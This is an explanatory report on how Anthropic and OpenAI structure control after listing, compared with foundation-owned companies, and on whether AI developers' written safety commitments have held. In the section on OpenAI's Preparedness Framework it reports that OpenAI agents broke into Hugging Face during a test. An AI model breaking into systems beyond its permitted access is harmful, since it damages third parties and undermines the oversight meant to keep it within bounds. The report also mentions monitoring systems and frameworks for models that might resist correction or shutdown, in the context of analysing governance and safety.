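Hart and Zingales say this danger is smaller than it once was. Delaware's courts have made it very hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a low price, and common takeover defences now effectively require a bidder to win a vote in which shareholders can express their values. But they think many directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise share value, so some drift may remain.

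### Does founder control prevent it?

Anthropic's structure addresses both parts of this argument well. Nobody can take it over without the founders' consent, because they hold 50.1% of the vote on mergers. Its directors also can't claim that the law requires them to put profit first. In the prospectus, Anthropic told buyers of its ordinary shares that they could not change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos.

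Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because its legal form includes a public purpose. Investors ordered several times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, but there could still have been a discount, since nobody knows what they would have paid for an otherwise identical company without a public purpose.

A lower share price can still put pressure on Anthropic without a shareholder vote. If the company needed to raise another $20 billion, it would have to issue about 241 million shares at $83 each, but 500 million if the price fell to $40. The same fall would reduce the value of an employee's 10,000-share grant from $830,000 to $400,000, making it easier for a competitor to hire her. Founders who wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to consider both effects, however many votes they had.

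Competition is another source of pressure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their models' safeguards as they faced more competition, including from open Chinese models that refuse fewer requests. A private developer would face this pressure too, but once a company is listed, investors reprice its shares every day as it loses customers.

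Kreps also doubts that people inside these companies can judge the public benefit well. She describes Silicon Valley as a bubble whose members believe their work is good for humanity and might not even ask the right questions about how to measure the benefit. If she is right, protecting the founders from investors could also make their mistakes harder to correct.

Meta is a good example of this risk. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes, which for years let the company resist shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Anthropic's shareholders would be just as powerless if they wanted the company to be more careful than its founders did.

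Hart and Zingales prefer letting shareholders vote on such policies, because a vote can favour either profit or the public. They accept that unequal voting rights can help a founder keep a company clean, but warn that such companies have their own governance problems. They are unsure whether benefit corporations would work, since a mission statement has to be clear without being too rigid, and someone has to be able to enforce it.

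### What happened at other companies that listed

Listed and private companies differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of listing. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew. The companies that withdrew might still have been weaker, so he used changes in the Nasdaq index while each company was preparing to sell shares. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw, but shouldn't otherwise affect the quality of its research years later.

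In the five years after companies went public, the average quality of their patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%, while companies that stayed private carried on as before (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013). Skilled inventors left the newly listed companies, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies still pursued innovation by hiring new people and buying more inventions from outside. *Going Public* (2015), published in the Journal of Marketing Research, predicts that newly listed companies will innovate more but take fewer risks.

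The loss of inventors is the most relevant finding for Anthropic, whose staff can now sell some of their shares. But the 40% figure may not apply to Anthropic, because Bernstein's method measures the effect on companies whose decision to list depended on market conditions, and Anthropic went ahead while share prices were falling. Patents may also be a poor measure of frontier developers' research, since these companies compete mainly through their models. The study didn't look at whether companies kept their public purpose.

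Investors may value a founder's control less as a company gets older. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched companies that had unequal voting rights with similar companies that didn't. On average, investors valued the companies with unequal voting rights more highly at the IPO, but this premium disappeared within a decade. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument that founders keep control even as their special insight fades.

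Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported a similar pattern in a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. Seven or more years after the IPO, investors placed a significantly lower value on companies whose founders could keep their extra votes forever than on companies that had set an end date for those votes. The end date might not explain the whole difference, because companies that choose to limit their founders' power may be better run in other ways.

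Anthropic falls between Jackson's two groups because its founders' share has no end date but begins to lose its power once two or fewer founders or successors remain. If Anthropic follows the usual pattern, investors will start to mind the founders' voting power in the early 2030s, when the founders could still have many years of control left. A lower valuation would make new shares more expensive to issue, and Anthropic's computing contracts run until 2045. It would not prove that the voting arrangement had failed, since Anthropic told investors from the start that its purpose might cost them money.

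## What do older companies with a public purpose show?

Anthropic's founder share dates from 2026 and OpenAI's current structure from 2025, so evidence on how such arrangements work over time has to come from older companies. Foundations have controlled some European businesses for more than a century. Companies that relied on a contract with their owner, or on a voluntary label, have had much more trouble protecting their purpose.

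### How a foundation controls a company

A foundation in this sense is a nonprofit that has no owners and holds enough votes in an ordinary company to choose the company's directors. The foundation's board usually appoints its own successors and must follow a charter, which the company's founder typically wrote. Nobody can buy the foundation, so nobody can take over the company without the foundation's consent.

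Such foundations control about a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. They are rare in the United States, where foundations usually keep their stakes in companies below 20% to preserve their tax privileges, according to *Foundation owned firms* (2020). (OpenAI's nonprofit held 26% of the business after the restructuring, but it has filed its tax returns as a public charity, a type of nonprofit that the limit generally doesn't cover.)

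| Company | Who holds the votes | Who has the claim on profits | Nearest feature at an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsberg (beer) | Carlsberg Foundation, about three-quarters | The foundation, about 30%; other shareholders | The OpenAI Foundation's control with a minority stake |
| Novo Nordisk (drugs) | Novo Nordisk Foundation, about three-quarters | The foundation, about 28%; other shareholders | The same |
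| Bosch (car parts and appliances) | A separate trust company, about 93% | A charitable foundation, about 94% | Founder LLC's votes without money |
| Zeiss (optics) | Carl Zeiss Foundation, all | The foundation, all | None |

Of every 100 Novo Nordisk shares, about 24 are A shares and 76 are B shares, and each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. The foundation's holding company owns all the A shares and about four of those 76 B shares, which gives it 77% of the votes with 28% of the shares.

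The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up in 1876 to support science, once had to own most of the company. In 2007 it changed its charter to let it own less than half of the shares, as long as it kept most of the votes. The next year, Carlsberg issued many new shares to help buy a British brewer. OpenAI's nonprofit made a similar trade when it accepted a smaller claim on extreme profits but kept the right to appoint directors. However, a Danish foundation needs the authorities' approval to change its charter, whereas California's attorney general would have to go to court to stop the OpenAI Foundation from giving up control.

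The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Zeiss foundation in 1889. Its statute forbids it to sell its shares in the company, whereas the OpenAI Foundation may give up its Class N shares. As a result, Zeiss's parent company can't raise money by selling its own shares, although it has sold shares in its medical business to the public. The rule didn't stop the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany from seizing the Zeiss works in Jena after the Second World War, and the foundation's business had to start again in the west.

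Bosch separates votes from money almost completely. Its charitable foundation receives nearly all the dividends but can't vote, while the trust company votes and receives almost nothing. The trust company's members include current and former Bosch managers, so insiders have a large say in who runs the business, as Anthropic's founders do through Founder LLC. But Anthropic's founders also own personal stakes worth billions of dollars, and their special share can end after most of them leave, whereas Bosch's arrangement has no such provision.

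### A foundation that replaced the board

In October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that seven directors, including its chair, would leave after a disagreement with the foundation. The company had been losing ground to the American firm Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted faster and more extensive changes. In November shareholders elected new directors. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, also became chair of the company.

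The right to elect directors worked here. Novo Nordisk's foundation held most of the votes, so the departing directors could not have won a contest, and no staff revolt reversed the decision, as one did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not replace directors as easily, because it can freely choose only three of seven. But the foundation acted to rescue the business, so the case doesn't show that a foundation would overrule a board that was making a lot of money in a way that betrayed the company's purpose.

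It also left the same person in charge of both boards. Among 110 foundation-owned Danish companies, those whose foundation's board was more separate from the company's board performed better, perhaps because the foundation's directors could judge the company more objectively. OpenAI's two boards have very little separation because they share most of their members.

### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

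*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012. It estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving past age 40, versus 10% for the others.

Those figures overstate how much foundation ownership helps a company survive. The foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average and the others had 38, and small firms close more often whoever owns them. Founders also tend to create a foundation late in life or in their wills, when the company is perhaps 30 years old, so companies that fail before then never become foundation-owned.

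To leave out early failures, Thomsen and colleagues also compared only companies that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned companies had gone, compared with 80% of the others. This is better evidence, but it still doesn't account for differences in company size. In a separate test that took account of size and profits, foundation-owned companies were less likely than others to close or be taken over, but the difference from family firms was not statistically significant. A family that refuses to sell may protect a company nearly as well as a charter does, as long as the heirs agree.

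Foundation-owned companies lost more managers each year than other companies, an average of 0.13 compared with 0.07, but mainly because they had more managers to lose. Once the researchers allowed for that and other differences, a foundation-owned company lost about 0.07 fewer managers a year, or one fewer every 14 years. The difference disappeared after a year in which the company lost money. Foundations seem to leave managers alone while the business is doing well and to be at least as ready as other owners to replace them when it isn't. A foundation that owned an AI developer might therefore replace a chief executive when the business was doing badly, but leave a reckless one in place while revenue was rising.

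Foundation-owned companies also borrow less, which helps them survive a bad year. Their owners' money funded 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at other companies.

### Are they more profitable, and do they keep their purpose?

Many economists expected foundation-owned companies to perform badly, because a foundation's directors don't get richer when the company does well and nobody can buy the company to replace poor managers. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) tested this on 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020, including 97 that foundations controlled. It matched the foundation-controlled companies with others of similar size in the same industry.

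The foundation-owned companies earned 12.1% a year on their assets before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10% for the others. On $10 billion of assets, that difference is about $210 million a year. Investors also valued the foundation-owned companies more highly relative to their assets. Foundations that own companies, including the Carlsberg Foundation, helped pay for this research, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. Studies of German firms have had mixed results.

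Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies on a stock exchange earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than similar private ones, and invested less. They suggest that outside shareholders' demands for short-term earnings may weaken the advantages of a patient owner. Another possible explanation is that the companies that listed already had weaker businesses and needed the money. If the pressure from shareholders is real, listing in 2027 would expose OpenAI to it, even though its new shareholders couldn't appoint directors.

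None of these numbers measures purpose. Foundation-owned companies are more likely than others to state a purpose beyond profit, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already stated one. Ratings of environmental and social conduct come closer to measuring purpose. Listed foundation-owned companies score better on them than comparable family firms, though they have not clearly outscored companies with ordinary investors. Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* argues that foundations can help companies serve society but need exceptional leadership and robust governance.

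*Foundation owned firms* found signs that employees of German companies owned by foundations have more power than employees of other companies, since no owner has a personal fortune at stake. OpenAI's staff had that kind of power in 2023, though they also had their own money at stake.

### Perhaps founders give away only their best companies

Founders rarely set up a foundation to own a company that is about to fail. They may also choose foundation ownership because the company already has steady profits and a cautious culture. In either case, foundation-owned companies would do well even if the foundation contributed nothing.

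Schröder and Thomsen reply that foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder can see that far ahead. Unusually high profits also tend to shrink towards the average within about five years, so a head start should have worn off. This is a good answer if the head start came from luck or a popular product, but a weaker one if the founder passed on something that lasts, such as a famous brand or a habit of hiring well. Companies whose foundations had to sell also drop out of a sample like this, which makes foundation-owned companies look better.

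The 2008 financial crisis is a better test because it hit companies while their ownership stayed the same. Foundation-owned companies recovered more of their market value afterwards than the matched companies did. They also seem to have cut fewer jobs, though the evidence for this is weak. But companies with careful managers would probably have coped better under any form of ownership, so the test can't fully separate the effect of ownership from that of management. Schröder and Thomsen claim only that foundation ownership can compete with other forms.

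Selection matters even more for AI developers, because they are so unlike the companies that founders usually give to foundations. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership doesn't suit every company, since the company must earn enough profit to pay for much of its own growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead depended heavily on outside investors.

### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

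Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose founders were known for their political activism, in 2000. The sale agreement set up an independent board to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. Unilever controlled finances and operations and could choose the chief executive after consulting the board. The board's members didn't own the business, so their powers depended on the sale agreement.

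In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by selling or restricting their investments in its owner, Unilever. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that would keep selling the ice cream in the territories. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, and a judge refused to block the deal. The two sides settled in December 2022, and the ice cream stayed on sale.

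Ben & Jerry's filed a second lawsuit in 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking its statements on Gaza and other subjects. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in 2025, and the dispute passed to the new company. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that several claims about corporate control and money could continue.

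Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen says the company appointed the directors improperly, while the company says it was following the merger agreement. The foundation had said in July that its funding had been cut and its operations were at risk, although Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

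By late October the founders of Ben & Jerry's were exploring a plan to separate the business from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum would have to agree, but it told Reuters that the brand was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Cohen said he could only try to create more public pressure on Magnum to sell, according to *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*, a French version of the Reuters report.

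Ben & Jerry's independent board used its right to sue Unilever and won a settlement, but Unilever could use its rights as owner much faster. It could sell a business and replace the chief executive while the board was still preparing its arguments. Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it holds a share that elects directors, and it can use that share without going to court each time. Its weak point is that the founders likely have a say over the seventh board seat. The latest dispute at Ben & Jerry's is also about who chooses board members.

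Another difference is how the two foundations are funded. The Ben & Jerry's foundation depended on payments from the company it might want to criticise. The OpenAI Foundation owns OpenAI shares worth many billions of dollars, so the company can't silence it by stopping a grant. But those shares lose value if the Foundation holds the company back.

Ben & Jerry's still campaigns. In September 2026 its spokesperson pointed to recent stands on immigration enforcement, voting rights and refugees, according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026). Magnum can fairly say that the brand remains activist under its ownership. The founders complain that Magnum now has too much influence over which causes the brand may take up. Fried and Reiter's work suggests that an owner might want some protection from independent guardians, and the 2021 decision shows why. But Unilever had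 enough protection to defeat the board on the issue the board cared about most.

### Etsy and the limits of a label

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corporation in 2012. The certification comes from B Lab, a nonprofit that scores companies on how they treat workers, communities and the environment. A company can hold this private certification without being a public benefit corporation, which is a legal form, and vice versa.

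Etsy listed in April 2015 with one class of ordinary shares and no special voting rights for its founders. Its share price soon fell well below the offering price. In 2017 an investor with a small stake publicly demanded lower costs, and other investment firms bought shares. The board replaced the chief executive that May, and Etsy cut more than a fifth of its jobs that year.

B Lab required certified companies to adopt a legal form that protected their purpose where the law offered one. For Etsy, this meant becoming a public benefit corporation, which then required the votes of two-thirds of the shares. Etsy decided not to seek those votes and let its certification lapse at the end of 2017. B Lab could withdraw its label but had no power over Etsy's board. Only the shareholders did, because they could replace the directors, and they influenced the board without having to do so.

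Anthropic and OpenAI have avoided this particular problem. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before it listed, so it never had to ask public investors to approve the change. Its founders' 50.1% also prevents an investor with a small stake from threatening to replace the directors. OpenAI's Class N shares would give its Foundation similar protection after a listing.

Etsy's business did much better after 2017, and the company continued to set and report environmental and social goals, so losing the certificate doesn't prove that its managers stopped caring about its purpose. But they could now decide how much to pursue that purpose without an outside body checking their work, and sellers who had trusted the label could object only by leaving.

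### Bell Labs and the income of a monopoly

AT&T, the American telephone company, set up Bell Labs in 1925. For nearly 60 years, its researchers had unusual freedom to work on problems that wouldn't immediately lead to a product, although Bell Labs never had a charter that protected its research from its owner. They invented the transistor in 1947, and one of them, Claude Shannon, published the mathematical theory of information the following year.

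AT&T could afford this because it had a monopoly on most American telephone service. Regulators set its prices to cover its approved costs, including research, plus a reasonable profit. If 50 million subscribers each paid an extra 50 cents a month, for example, the lab would receive $300 million a year. Subscribers couldn't switch to a cheaper company that did no research. In return, the government used a 1956 settlement to keep AT&T out of most other businesses and make it license its existing patents, largely without charge, so other companies could build on the lab's work.

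The US government sued AT&T in 1974 to break up its telephone monopoly, and the company gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept Bell Labs, but the local companies set up their own research organisation, and their customers no longer paid for Bell Labs. AT&T now had to compete on price for long-distance calls and equipment, so its managers had more reason to ask what each project would earn.

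Bell Labs still exists under its own name, but it has lost the research freedom that made it famous. In the 1980s its scientists did work that later won Nobel Prizes. In 1996 AT&T put most of the lab into a new equipment company, Lucent, whose sales crashed a few years later. By 2008 Lucent's successor was withdrawing from basic physics. Nokia now owns Bell Labs, which works mainly on communications technology.

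The only right that mattered was the government's power to enforce competition law, which it used to help telephone customers rather than to harm research. Google DeepMind similarly depends on its parent's profits. In 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, though he later declined to break up the company.

Anthropic has no protected income of this kind. It pays for research partly with revenue from customers who can switch to a competitor. Its research is therefore secure only while it helps sell Claude or investors will fund it. Safety research that neither helps sell Claude nor attracts investors would be vulnerable to cuts, as basic physics was at Lucent, unless the directors chose to protect it.

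### Where the comparison breaks down

None of these companies grew as fast as Anthropic has. Between 2010 and 2019, sales at foundation-owned companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland grew about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than sales at matched companies, and the gap was widest among the fastest growers. Their foundations may have avoided growth that could endanger the company, or owners with modest ambitions may have been more likely to choose a foundation. An AI developer that accepted slower growth could fall behind its rivals and struggle to pay for computing it had already ordered.

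The need for capital also gives investors more power. Carlsberg's foundation went more than a century before it relaxed its control for one large acquisition, while OpenAI has changed its structure twice in its first ten years to attract investors. A foundation that pays for growth out of profits can refuse an investor's terms, but a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars every year has to keep negotiating.

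Mistakes at these companies were also less dangerous and easier to correct. Beer and ice cream can harm people, but not on the scale of the global catastrophe that OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned advanced AI might cause. Ben & Jerry's can publish next year a statement that its owner blocked this year, and Novo Nordisk's foundation could wait for a shareholders' meeting to replace the board. But a company can release a dangerous AI model in an afternoon, and it can't take the model back once people have downloaded it. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has the power to halt a release that quickly. Nobody at the older companies had a comparable power, so their histories offer no evidence on whether a committee would use it against a profitable product.

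## Have written safety commitments held as the companies grew?

AI developers have mostly kept their promises to test models and publish the results, and have made more such promises. Their promises to pause development have held up less well. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay only in certain situations, all of which depend on its competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also added provisions about competitors to their rules.

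### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI used its Charter's promise to step aside as a way to win trust. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise and the cap on investors' profits as ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, but Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the new principles from April 2026 left out the promise.

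OpenAI has not clearly broken the promise, and it would be hard to prove that it had, because OpenAI decides whether a competitor shares its values and how close that competitor is to AGI. If OpenAI thought that Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI by 2028, it could still say that its own chance was 65%, so Anthropic wasn't going to get there first.

### The mission in OpenAI's tax returns

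American nonprofits describe their mission in a public tax return every year. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the mission statements in OpenAI's returns. In the earliest ones, OpenAI described helping the world build safe AI without needing to make money. In 2022 it added that its AI should "safely" benefit humanity. The return for 2024, which came out in November 2025, replaced this wording with one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) points out that the new sentence doesn't mention safety.

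Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it signals that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. But the change is less worrying than its timing suggests, because OpenAI had used the shorter sentence in public since at least 2019 and was updating its tax return to match.

Ebrahim is more persuasive when he argues that the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission doesn't mention safety. A director could claim that releasing a risky model early benefits humanity. OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California partly fill this gap by letting the Foundation's safety committee halt a release. But OpenAI made those promises to state officials who were reviewing its restructuring, and the mission alone would not have required them.

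### A fifth of the computing

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, spread over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team that was to use it. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would move the work to its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed people, reported that month that the team had never received close to the promised share.

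OpenAI never published figures that would settle whether it kept the pledge. The pledge covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it required a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing then and 1,000 two years later, the promised 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 2%. It is therefore hard to blame the failure on rising costs. A more likely reason is that OpenAI was short of chips in 2023 and 2024, and other teams wanted the same ones.

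OpenAI now devotes substantial computing power to monitoring what its models do, which is different from the research it pledged in 2023 on how to make future models trustworthy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which rated each model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating was medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

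In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these limits with a requirement for safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. It also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to stay more protective than the competitor. These are real restrictions, and the announcement would let outsiders see that OpenAI had used the clause, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

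The changes in 2026 tightened safeguards instead. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It said the attack was not the only reason and that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of advanced models that use outside tools, and its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*).

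Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the critical level for cyberattacks, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The old framework had concentrated on checks before release, so this proposal extends them to training, where the July attack showed they were needed. However, OpenAI was still writing the rules that would bind it to this requirement, and it called the first version "initial guidelines".

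### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it with stricter safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely blank. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the first version as a commitment to pause.

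The October 2024 version kept that commitment. Anthropic also listed where it had fallen short in the first year, according to its policy history (2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. The lapses were small and Anthropic reported them voluntarily, but it responded to the missed deadline partly by extending the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed work.

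In May 2025, Anthropic loosened a security standard shortly before it had to meet it. The third level requires Anthropic to protect its models from theft. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats those protections had to withstand, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and later that month it put the third level into effect for the first time.

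Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version of February 2026, replaced the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from a more demanding list of what the whole industry should do. It promises to delay development or release in two situations, both of which involve a model able to compress two years of ordinary AI progress into one:

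- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

This leaves out the situation that looks most likely, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that situation, but it must publish a report on the risks and explain why it is going ahead. If its argument rests heavily on competitors being dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. That gives the trustees a kind of veto that their special share doesn't, though the board only has to consult them before changing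 the policy.

Other parts of the policy got stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It promised risk reports every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to well over 70 pages. It also published goals that outsiders can check. One was to find ways around its own safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, although Anthropic made that assessment itself.

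### Would stopping alone reduce the risk?

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February change. Its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they couldn't show that it was dangerous either, which made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act. The American government had become less interested in regulating AI. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone, since the research organisation RAND had described security against the best state hackers as "currently not possible".

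Its main argument is that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same argument.

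To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose Anthropic and two competitors each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If Anthropic stops, the competitors' two points remain. If it continues, it adds its own point, so continuing would make the world safer only if its research, example and lobbying cut the competitors' two points by more than half. If Anthropic's safeguards reduced its own contribution to 0.2 points, a cut of just over 10% would be enough.

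The argument is therefore strong only if the developer's own models are very safe, and the original commitment was meant to ensure that Anthropic's models were safe enough before it continued. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which would raise the competitors' risk. A pause might also leave Anthropic with some influence, and could even persuade a government to act.

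Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. A promise to pause matters most when competitors won't pause, and Anthropic gave up its promise in those circumstances. By then the company had enjoyed some of the promise's benefits. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice.

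The change was a little less abrupt than it may appear, because a footnote in the October 2024 version already said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic made this exception central to the policy, while saying that the situation the exception covers "has not yet arisen".

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the revision among several retreats by Anthropic. He also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei answered by listing decisions that had involved a sacrifice for the company, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China (Mowshowitz covers the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Those decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for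 safety, but they don't answer the complaint about commitments, because Anthropic chose each one at the time rather than being bound to it in advance. Nor does its April 2026 clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. Anthropic always had that freedom, and the old policy was valuable because it could require the company to pause.

OpenAI has since made much the same argument. It said in late 2026 that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It proposed thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, but did not specify the first threshold or how developers would pass it.

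### The first test of Anthropic's new policy

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the policy's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold can be reached in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, which Anthropic said it didn't have. The other is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, largely because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

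Zinner found the announcement in an amended prospectus but could not find a separate one on Anthropic's website. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice such an acceleration until afterwards. It then added that this had already happened. Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to tell investors, so its stock market listing may have led it to disclose the news sooner.

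At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development, have AI search them for misconduct by people or AI systems, and test its models' values more systematically, but it doesn't have to stop development. Neither of the two promises to delay seems to apply, since OpenAI is a close competitor and the July attack makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's safeguards are strong. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January, but Amodei presented this as a choice.

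### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. This commitment was already weaker than Anthropic's at the time because it allowed the company to do something other than pause.

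In February 2025, Google DeepMind added recommended security levels for each dangerous ability to its Frontier Safety Framework. It also said that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer has them, so its decision to adopt them might depend on what others did. Anthropic drew much more criticism when it made the same argument a year later, probably because it had originally promised more. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, in September 2025, was stronger in some respects, covering models that could manipulate large numbers of people and models that might resist correction or shutdown.

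Google has sometimes fallen short of its safety commitments. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused it of breaking an international pledge to be open about its testing. Google replied that the early release had been experimental, which is a poor excuse, since anyone could use the model.

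### What independent reviewers found

Most outside assessments rely on what companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%, but a low score there could mean either poor security or good security that a company keeps secret. The study covered only those eight promises, so OpenAI's record on its 20% pledge didn't affect its score.

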